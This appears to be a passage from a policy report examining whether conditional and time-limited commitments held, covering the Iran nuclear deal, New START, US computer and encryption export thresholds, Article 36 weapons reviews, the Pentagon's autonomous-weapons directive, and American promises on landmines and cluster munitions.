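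Very little of this happened because a time limit expired. The UN arms embargo ended on schedule in 2020 and the missile restrictions in 2023, but Iran broke the enrichment caps long before they were due to expire. It began doing so fourteen months after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, and gave the withdrawal as its reason. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites because of the war.

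The end dates mattered indirectly. Trump cited them as a reason for leaving the deal, and the worry had some basis. President Obama had said in 2015 that after about thirteen years, the time Iran would need to produce material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero. The European governments also had to use snapback before October 2025 or lose the option. They offered to postpone it if Iran admitted inspectors, accounted for its stockpile and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not meet their terms.

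If the United States had stayed in the deal, the caps would probably have held at least until the centrifuge limit ended in January 2026. Nobody can know what Iran would have done after that, so the deal provides almost no evidence about whether its end dates were too early.

### New START

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments extended it by the full five years in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire. Keeping its limits legally binding after that would have required a new agreement.

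The treaty also allowed either side to raise the matter in a joint commission if it believed that a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm was emerging. This provision became relevant after President Putin presented new nuclear weapons in 2018. Russia accepted that the treaty covered two of them, Avangard and Sarmat. Avangard, a manoeuvring glider, flew on a type of missile the treaty already counted, and Russia showed it to American inspectors in 2019. Sarmat was a large intercontinental missile of the ordinary kind. American officials argued that a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo were new kinds of strategic arms. Russian officials replied that these fell outside the treaty's categories.

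The clause could not settle the argument, because a country could deploy the weapon while the talks continued. Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty had been stricter, since it barred deployment until both sides agreed. In practice, New START covered only those new weapons that fitted its old definitions.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia and the United States also stopped exchanging data. The American government later reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024.

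In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but Washington did not take up the offer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

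The six months ended in August without a new agreement. A source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. Russia's envoy in Geneva told the state news agency Sputnik that Washington had let the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its spare nuclear capacity (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). The United States does have warheads in storage that it could load onto existing missiles, but the envoy had an incentive to blame Washington.

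In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty covering all nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, Sputnik, 2026), but neither this agreement nor the earlier statements set any limits.

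Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Russia and the United States are still within the old limits, because satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries.

### Which limits outlived their dates

The 1972 freeze lasted because both governments wanted a new treaty and expected to finish it soon, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The freeze didn't block any U.S. plans, but it restricted Soviet plans, and the Soviet Union dismantled older launchers to stay within the limits.

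Conditions were less favorable for New START in 2026. No talks on a successor were close to finishing, neither side could inspect the other's warheads, and American officials were worried about China, which the treaty did not bind. In return for promising to stay at 1,550 warheads, the United States would have gotten restraint only from Russia.

The cruise missile limit was the least likely to be renewed. NATO had decided in December 1979 to deploy the missiles from 1983, so renewal would have meant cancelling a programme that several governments had already defended to their voters. A limit seems to last longest when nobody has a finished or nearly finished weapon to deploy once it ends. The American break with SALT II in 1986 is a partial exception, since the United States could have delayed the bomber. These cases are too few to establish a rule.

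| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The 1972 freeze on missile launchers ends after five years | October 1977 | Lapsed; the United States observed it until 1986, and the Soviet Union promised the same |
| The United States follows the SALT limits only while the Soviet Union does | May 1986, in Reagan's judgment | Carried out |
| The cruise missile limits end with 1981 | December 1981 | Lapsed before the missiles were ready; never legally in force |
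| Relief for Iran comes early if the IAEA reaches its broader conclusion | Never reached | Untested |
| Iran may stop complying if sanctions return | 2018; Iran acted from July 2019 | Carried out |
| UN arms and missile restrictions on Iran end | October 2020 and October 2023 | Lapsed; snapback restored them |
| UN sanctions return if a participant reports serious Iranian breaches | September 2025 | Carried out; Iran, Russia and China reject the result |
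| Iran's caps on enrichment level and stockpile end | January 2031 | Untested; Iran broke them in 2019 |
| Either side may raise a new kind of strategic arm under New START | From 2018 | Carried out by the United States; no new limit followed |
| New START's limits end | February 2026 | Lapsed; later compliance is unclear |

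## Did export limits on computers and encryption keep pace with the technology?

Export controls restricted sales of computers above a stated speed rather than expiring on a set date, and officials could raise the limit as computers improved. At first they raised it too slowly, and in 1999 some American desktop computers exceeded a limit written for high-performance machines. In 2002 the government set the limit too high, at a speed that only one of the ten manufacturers it had named could reach. Limits on encryption fell behind too. By mid-1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 could break codes that the United States still considered too strong to export freely.

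### From a list of machines to a number

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Members could block one another's sales. CoCom ended in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to license. A member may even sell what another has refused to sell (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

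Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed a licence. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recounts how the personal computer made such licensing impossible, because factories around the world were making millions of them. The United States began exempting personal computers from licensing in January 1985 and concentrated on supercomputers, which only American and Japanese companies then made. For seven years the American and Japanese governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware and adjust for the length of the numbers it handles.

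From 1996, the American limit also depended on the buyer's country. The tiers below follow McLoughlin and Fergusson and *Export Controls* (1999), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

| Tier | Examples | Licence needed in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | South America, Southeast Asia, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
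| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Sales essentially prohibited |

Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. According to testimony in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), licence applications fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997. Meanwhile, Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules, and a Sun computer ended up at a Chinese military research institute.

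Congress responded in November 1997 with the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and gave four departments ten days to object. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

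The main limits for tier 3 countries changed as follows. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and the Federal Register (2000) contain the official text of two of the increases.

| Decision | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS (before the tiers existed) |
| December 1993 | 1,500 MTOPS (before the tiers existed) |
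| October 1995 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers (from January 2000), 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| December 2005 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a new unit in force from April 2006 |

### The two bounds

The 1995 increase drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*, which the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned from Stanford University. In it, Goodman and colleagues argued that a threshold makes sense only if some important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries are capable of working on those problems, and the computers have features that make it possible to control their sale.

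These premises give a lower and an upper bound for the threshold. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control, either because dealers sell it everywhere or because the countries of concern can build it themselves. Whether governments can control a machine depends partly on its size, how many are made, how many dealers sell it and how easily a buyer can add processors later. A threshold below this bound burdens exporters without keeping the computers from the countries of concern.

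Dangerous uses set the upper bound on the threshold, because a threshold above the minimum needed for an important job leaves some computers that can do it uncontrolled. The researchers asked weapons designers, codebreakers and military planners for the smallest computer that could do each job usefully, and looked up its MTOPS. They asked for the minimum because people generally use the fastest machine they can afford, so the machine in use is a poor guide to what the job needs.

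For mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Important military uses clustered from about 7,000 MTOPS, and again from about 10,000. That left a usable gap in 1995, but it was about to close. The lower bound rises as the market grows, while the computing power needed for any given job falls as programmers find better methods. The gap stays open only if new and more demanding military uses keep appearing.

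The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers fitted this analysis well. The 2,000 limit for military buyers did not, since it was less than half the speed that the study considered controllable. A government may still want to refuse a weapons laboratory a computer it could get elsewhere, if only to make the computer harder to get. But Congress wrote the lower limit into law, and that limit caused the most trouble.

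GAO told the Senate in 1998 that the study offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. The researchers also had not assessed what China or Russia could do with them, although their instructions called for it. Their lead author replied that the government's data were too poor for such an assessment. GAO's own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department's licensing office, however, said in 1998 that computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997, as the study had predicted.

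Both statements can be true. GAO asked whether foreign competitors sold such machines, and few did. The Stanford researchers asked whether anyone could track American machines once thousands of dealers had them. The second question matters more for a limit meant to keep computers away from particular buyers, though the first matters to companies worried about losing sales.

A follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found export controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It was getting hard to name a use that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country and impossible on a computer anyone could buy.

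### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose mass-market computers have performance *P* today and double in performance every *D* months. After *t* months they reach *P* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to a threshold *T* and solving for *t* gives the threshold's remaining life:

*t* = *D* × log₂(*T*/*P*)

GAO's 1999 review included chip makers' performance estimates for that October. Intel expected its fastest single processor to rise from 1,710 to 2,667 MTOPS in about a year, which implies a doubling time of roughly 19 months. With the usual 18-month rule of thumb, the formula gives these results for the old limit of 2,000 MTOPS and the new limit of 6,500.

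| Computer, October 1999 | MTOPS | Life of the 2,000 limit | Life of the 6,500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Pentium III, 733 MHz | 1,710 | 4 months | 35 months |
| AMD Athlon, 700 MHz | 2,130 | Passed 2 months ago | 29 months |
| Motorola G4, 400 MHz | 2,469 | Passed 5 months ago | 25 months |
| Server with four Pentium III Xeons | 4,584 | Passed 22 months ago | 9 months |

For the G4, for example, log₂(2,000/2,469) is −0.30, and multiplying by 18 months gives about −5 months. The minus sign means the limit was already out of date when the chip came out.

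Apple put the G4 in a desktop computer that autumn. According to an Associated Press story quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), Apple could not market it in more than 50 countries until January. The administration had announced the higher limit in July 1999, but the 180-day wait delayed it. The law only required ten days' notice of each sale to a civilian buyer, but for a product that shops sell by the thousand, that was probably little different from a ban.

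The table also shows that the useful life of the 6,500 limit depends on which machine counts as mass-market. The limit appears adequate for two or three years if the test is a desktop computer, but only until July 2000 if it is a four-processor server. Officials seem to have had the server in mind, since GAO noted that the new limits roughly matched the four- and eight-processor Intel machines expected that July. By that test, the 6,500 limit had about six months of useful life when it took effect, so the administration needed the six-monthly reviews it had promised.

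Because the formula contains a logarithm, doubling a threshold makes it last only one doubling time longer, or 18 months here, whether it starts at 2,000 or 200,000. Delays also matter, because computers get about 26 percent faster during a six-month review and 8 percent faster during a 60-day one.

An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing performance levels instead. A threshold set at, say, four times the speed of a good desktop computer would never go out of date. But as computers improved, it would rise above the speed needed for every dangerous use, so officials would have to check that it still protected something. Regulators who set thresholds for AI training compute face the same choice between fixed and indexed levels.

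### Was 190,000 justified?

The American limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, doubling about every ten months. It rose faster than chips improved, but very unevenly. The 7,000 limit stood for three and a half years, and then the government raised it 27-fold in 30 months.

The 1997 law required the president to justify increases in the limit by assessing whether other countries could supply computers at the new level, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found in 1999 that the administration had covered the first two but not the third, and had written about the economic importance of the computer industry instead. The administration had also never defined "widely available", the term its case depended on.

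GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) more harshly criticized the increase in the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration had predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies expected to make them. GAO asked all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they lacked software and customers for it. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose trade coalition had asked for the increase. Commerce officials said they lacked the resources to study foreign supply properly.

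The Commerce Department answered that it had consulted widely and that the details of the server market were irrelevant, because buyers could link many small computers into a cluster and get the same power without buying any controlled machine. It quoted GAO's own December 2000 finding that the controls were "ineffective" for this reason. The State Department conceded gaps in the analysis but said that fast computers could not be controlled anyway. It said most weapons design could be done on uncontrolled machines and would just take slightly longer.

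GAO replied that clusters are slower and harder to operate, and that lifting the limit would let hostile countries avoid these problems. An October 2001 Defense Department study supported this, finding that clusters did not match the overall performance of the stand-alone machines American companies sold and should not be a reason to lift controls on every kind of fast computer.

GAO was right about the procedure. The law required three findings, and the administration did not make any of them properly. On the substance, the State Department had the better case, partly because of GAO's own evidence. GAO reported that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. It cited this to show how much military capability the higher limit would make available, but computers far below the old limit already met many of those needs. The Energy Department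 had judged that machines of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's bomb designers, and that India and Pakistan could use machines of 1,000 to 4,000. By 2002 an ordinary dealer could supply such machines. For nuclear weapons, at least, computers powerful enough to help designers were already widely available, so no threshold could have done much good.

The increase also changed little in practice. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Checks after a sale were weak. In early 2002, more than 700 inspections in China had still not been done, some of them for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled.

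The more lasting damage may have been diplomatic. Other Wassenaar members still had a control level of 28,000 and complained that the United States had acted alone. The Commerce Department said it had only widened an exception to the licence rule, and that most members wanted to drop computer controls altogether. The members agreed to raise the level to 190,000 in December 2002, and the United States adopted that as its general control level a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

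### A new unit

By then few people defended MTOPS. The measure counted simple operations that cheap chips could do quickly for video and sound, so it overstated those chips' usefulness for science by as much as a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary processors from vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and suit many weapons calculations. Replacing MTOPS took years, partly because Congress had written it into the 1997 law. In December 2001 the United States cited that law as one reason for rejecting a European proposal to abolish the measure.

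The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced the earlier measure with adjusted peak performance, which counts only high-precision arithmetic. It is the sum of all processors' peak rates, with each rate multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others.

The rules on which processors to add together affect a computer's score more than the weights do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) compares two machines built from similar AMD processors, with each processor rated at 0.00156 weighted teraflops. In the Cray XT3, which links its processors through a special network, every processor counts. A model with 1,024 of them scores about 1.6, more than twice the limit of 0.75. If the owner links standard servers with ordinary Ethernet cable,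 only the fastest server counts, so a cluster of four-processor servers scores 0.006 regardless of how many servers it has.

This makes sense as an admission of what governments could control, though it looks absurd as a way to limit computing power. Governments could track a few hundred Crays but not Ethernet cable. The Bureau said that the 0.75 level took account of Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The new unit was better than MTOPS at identifying machines that governments could control, but no better at measuring how much a determined country could compute.

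### Forty bits and fifty-six

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and an attacker can always try every possible key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try. The United States treated most encryption software as a munition until the end of 1996. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export mass-market products, but in general only with keys of up to 40 bits. American customers could buy 128-bit versions of web browsers that were exported with 40-bit keys.

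The two-bound method shows why this limit had problems from the start. Using a longer key takes almost no extra effort, so competent programmers anywhere could write 128-bit encryption software, and some foreign companies sold it. The lower bound was therefore as high as programmers chose to make it. The government wanted exported keys short enough for its own agencies to break, but customers wanted keys that criminals and competitors couldn't break. As computing got cheaper, no key length satisfied both.

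In October 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years from January 1997 if they committed to building in key recovery, a way for police with legal authority to obtain the key. The government would renew permission every six months if a company was making progress.

That January the graduate student Ian Goldberg broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers at Berkeley, in a contest run by RSA Data Security. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as much work, so the same computers would have needed about 26 years. In June 1997 volunteers pooling thousands of computers over the internet found one within five months of the contest's opening. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000.

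These times depend partly on luck, since the right key may turn up early or late in the search. Taken at face value, they mean that the attackers became about 4,000 times faster in 18 months. That is twelve doublings, which would take 18 years under the threshold-life formula. The formula assumes that one typical machine gets steadily faster. It fails when people can divide the work among many machines or build specialized ones, and key searches can be divided almost perfectly. Clustering undermined the computer limits in the same way.

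In September 1998 the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, and it published the rules on 31 December, as the two years ended. Also in December, Wassenaar members agreed to lift controls on 56-bit products, and on mass-market ones up to 64 bits. In January 2000 the United States dropped the key-length limit for most commercial products, though they still needed a technical review and could not be sold to embargoed countries. The broken keys made the old policy hard to defend, but industry's complaints about lost sales and other governments' reluctance to adopt key recovery probably mattered at least as much.

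| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers in tier 3 countries need a licence for computers above the limit | From 1996 | Evaded by linking smaller computers; some buyers simply broke the rule |
| The administration reviews computer limits every six months as chips improve | 2000 to 2002 | Carried out until January 2001; the next increase took a year |
| The president justifies increases on three grounds | 1999 to 2002 | Waived; the justifications were incomplete and Congress let the increases stand |
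| Companies may export 56-bit encryption for two years if they commit to key recovery | End of 1998 | Rewritten; the government dropped the key recovery requirement |

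## Did states give up weapons that failed their own standards?

Congress and its auditors could check whether a president had justified a higher limit on computer exports, but outsiders usually can't check a state's judgment of its own weapons. A 1977 treaty requires more than 170 states to decide whether each new weapon is lawful, but hardly any weapon is publicly known to have failed. The United States promised to join the ban on landmines by 2006, if it found alternatives, and to stop using unreliable cluster munitions after 2018. It dropped both promises before they came due because its armed forces judged the replacements inadequate, though the promises still changed what it bought.

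### Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers every new "weapon, means or method of warfare", including tactics as well as hardware. The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international rule that binds that state. The most important rules forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that soldiers cannot aim at a military target. Treaties on particular weapons bind only the states that joined them, so the same bomb can pass review in one country and fail in another.

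The ICRC, the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, says the duty to review weapons covers research, prototypes and purchases, including weapons bought off the shelf. Lawyers can therefore object before an army has spent much money on a weapon.

The article lacks most of the other parts of a working commitment. The ICRC notes in its guide to these reviews that the article does not specify how a state should carry one out. It names no reviewer and sets no deadline. A state need not publish its conclusion, report it to anyone or let outsiders check it. The article also doesn't specify what a state must do if a weapon fails, although using an unlawful weapon would still break the underlying rules.

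Of the 174 states that had ratified the Protocol, the ICRC knew of only 15 to 20 that conducted their own reviews. Many others relied on information from manufacturers or on another country's review. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, although it never ratified the Protocol.

Much of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from the governments that conduct them. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries, based on the governments' own answers to a questionnaire. Such answers can establish which officials sit on a review board, but not whether they ever reject a weapon.

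Well-documented cases of a review stopping or changing a weapon are very hard to find. The best-known publicly available American legal opinions are approvals, such as those for an open-tipped sniper bullet and a combat shotgun. In 1988 US Army lawyers also concluded that lasers used to blind soldiers would be lawful, seven years before governments agreed to ban them.

The lack of published refusals may be because lawyers who advise early get unlawful designs altered or dropped before anyone has to refuse them formally, or because reviewers approve whatever the armed forces want. Governments have a fair reason for secrecy, since a published refusal would reveal to rivals what a government had tried to build and how it worked, but secrecy also shields a review process that never refuses anything from scrutiny.

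Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, reported that several states supported exchanging their review procedures and developing common standards. These steps would make careless procedures easier to spot, but they wouldn't show whether any state had ever rejected a weapon after a careful review.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense has published much more about how it reviews autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 allowed such weapons without special approval if they used non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment, or if an operator supervised them and they defended bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks without targeting people. Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other autonomous weapon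 twice, first before its formal development began and then before the armed forces fielded it.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called this "in effect a moratorium", but one with two loopholes. The senior officials could approve a lethal system. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive many of the testing and design requirements in cases of urgent military need, a term the directive did not define. Only the legal review was always mandatory.

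The department also had to renew, cancel or recertify the 2012 text within five years, and the text was due to expire on 21 November 2022. Officials reissued it in 2017 without substantive change, and a revised version took effect on 25 January 2023, two months after the expiry date. The revision formally cancels the 2012 directive, so the department seems to have treated the old text as still in force.

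The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the two rounds of approval. It adds that an approved weapon must go through both again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change enough to fall outside the original approval. This is a sensible answer to the question of when a review is due, which Article 36 leaves open and Buchan (2026) takes up in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*.

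Other changes loosened the wording. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the old directive required tests to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the new one requires tests to provide only "sufficient confidence" of this. Neither version defines the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that every weapon must allow.

The exemptions, like the ban on blinding lasers, depend on how officials intend to use a weapon. A missile that can find its own targets does not need senior review if the armed forces intend to use it only against targets a person has chosen and give it no autonomous mode. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons technically capable of autonomy are in service as semi-autonomous ones because of policy alone. The policy may really keep a person in charge, so this isn't necessarily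 evasion. But it means the armed forces can acquire the capability without triggering senior review, and could later be ordered to use it.

No approval or refusal under the directive is public. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials may have granted waivers. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) questioned the department for months after the revision and learned little more.

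Congress has since added reporting requirements, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three. The defense secretary must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and report any waiver of a review within 30 days. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the waiver notice to state the reason for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary can put details in a classified annex. These laws make it harder for officials to waive a review unnoticed, but they do not let Congress overrule one.

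The directive itself may not last in its present form. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year as AI improves, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later about the danger that a hurried revision would pose to American and allied troops. On 13 August, three weeks before the deadline, the Department of War's *DoW Directives* still listed the version of January 2023. (The department had begun using its older name the previous year.)

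A Senate committee's draft defence bill, by contrast, would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also spell out what human judgment requires, including a way for operators to stop an attack and records of how the weapon selected its targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check the weapons, although that year's budget request proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds. If the bill passed in that form, officials could no longer remove the review by rewriting their own directive.

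American officials have also kept the option of loosening their restraint. According to the Congressional Research Service, they have said that the United States may be "compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This condition works like the escalator clauses in the naval treaties, except that nobody has said what a competitor must build or how anyone would confirm it.

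### Landmines by 2006

In September 1997 negotiators in Oslo finished a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. The United States had asked for two exceptions. One was for South Korea, where mines would slow a North Korean attack on Seoul. The other was for "mixed systems", which scatter antitank mines together with antipersonnel mines that stop enemy soldiers from clearing them by hand. The other governments refused, and President Clinton did not sign.

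In May 1998 Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy that the United States would sign the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if it had identified and fielded suitable alternatives to both kinds of mine. Clinton made this official policy the following month. The promise did not define "suitable." The Pentagon, which wanted to keep the mines, ran the search for alternatives and would also judge whether they were good enough, much as AI companies evaluate their own models.

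One candidate from the research programme, called RADAM, would have packed existing antitank and antipersonnel mines into the same artillery shell. The treaty would have banned RADAM too, and the Army abandoned it. For another candidate, the defence research agency DARPA worked on antitank mines that could hop into gaps an enemy had cleared, which might have removed the need for antipersonnel mines to protect them.

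The most practical alternative was Spider. When someone touches its tripwire, a soldier at a distance receives a signal and decides whether to fire. Because a person makes that decision, the treaty allows Spider. But the Army planned an override that would let the tripwire set off the charge directly, which would have made Spider a landmine. The Army later dropped the override after criticism from Congress and campaigners.

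In 2001 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, expected new technology to produce systems that complied with the treaty and outperformed existing mines, but mostly after 2006. So the deadline was probably too early for a full replacement. An official could honestly have concluded that the condition was unlikely to be met in time and still supported joining the treaty later.

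In February 2004, before the date arrived, the Bush administration announced that the United States would not join the treaty. After 2010 it would give up "persistent" mines, which stay active for years, but it would keep mines that destroy themselves within hours or days. If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the battery runs down within a few months and the mine can no longer explode as designed.

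Officials argued that mines let a small force hold off a larger one, and that no other weapon could do everything a mine did. They also said persistent mines had caused the humanitarian crisis, while self-destructing mines had proved extremely reliable in tests. The new policy was stricter than the treaty in one respect, since it also gave up persistent antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows.

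Critics answered that an active self-destructing mine explodes whether a soldier or a child triggers it, and that aircraft and artillery can scatter thousands of them in unmarked areas. They also questioned the military need. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly supported a ban as militarily responsible. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in that war, but the General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the Pentagon had supplied no evidence of their effect on the enemy.

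The critics have the better evidence on past wars, though it comes mostly from conflicts in which the United States was attacking. Korea was a harder case, because the mines there would help defend a short front close to a large city. That argument justified an exception for Korea, but it didn't justify the 2004 policy, which kept mines for use everywhere.

Later presidents tightened and loosened the policy without asking Congress or any other government.

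| Date | American policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 2004, Bush | Keeps self-destructing mines for use anywhere and gives up persistent ones after 2010 |
| 2014, Obama | Ends production and purchases, and rules out use except in Korea |
| January 2020, Trump | Lets commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
| June 2022, Biden | Restores the limit to Korea |
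| November 2024, Biden | Agrees to send self-destructing mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025, Trump | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly rescinds the 2022 limits and orders a new policy |

The technology changed little between 2014 and 2025. The main differences were who was president and, from 2022, the war in Ukraine. Without a clear definition of a suitable alternative, no engineering result could have obliged any of these governments to sign.

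### One percent unexploded

The promise on cluster munitions fixed that flaw by setting a numerical limit. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases smaller bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In January 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that no more than 1 percent of submunitions should fail to explode in new designs that reached a production decision from 2005 onward. But his order allowed the armed forces to use the large stocks they already had.

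In June 2008, three weeks after negotiators in Dublin adopted a treaty banning most cluster munitions, Defense Secretary Robert Gates extended the standard to existing American stocks. After 2018, American forces were to use only cluster munitions that left at most 1 percent of their armed submunitions unexploded in all the places where they might have to fight. Until then, a senior commander had to approve the use of any that exceeded that limit.

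The older M26 rocket carried 644 submunitions, and a launcher held twelve rockets, so a full salvo scattered 7,728. At the 16 percent failure rate the Pentagon had reported for this rocket, about 1,236 would remain unexploded on the ground, compared with about 77 at a 1 percent rate.

Proving that a weapon meets the standard takes many tests. If one submunition in a hundred fails, the chance that *n* of them all explode is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches 299. Testers who want 95 percent confidence must therefore see about 300 explode without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 475. Mud, snow and trees make failures more likely, so a good result on a hard, flat test range is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform on other ground.

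The armed forces found replacements for some of the old weapons. The Army bought a rocket warhead that sprays about 160,000 tungsten fragments instead of releasing submunitions, so it leaves no small unexploded bombs. The Air Force already had the CBU-105, a bomb with 40 submunitions that are designed to detect vehicles, and its manufacturer said it met the 1 percent standard. But the Army had no adequate replacement for its large stock of artillery shells.

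On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the promise. Commanders could keep using the old munitions until the armed forces had enough better ones, and he set no new deadline. New purchases still had to meet the 1 percent standard or have other safety features, such as a way to deactivate themselves.

The military argument was mainly about North Korea. A few cluster munitions can hit many guns or vehicles spread over an area. Ordinary shells could take more rounds and more time to hit the same targets, and North Korean artillery could keep firing at Seoul in the meantime. Officials said that giving up cluster munitions early would risk defeat and more casualties, including civilian ones.

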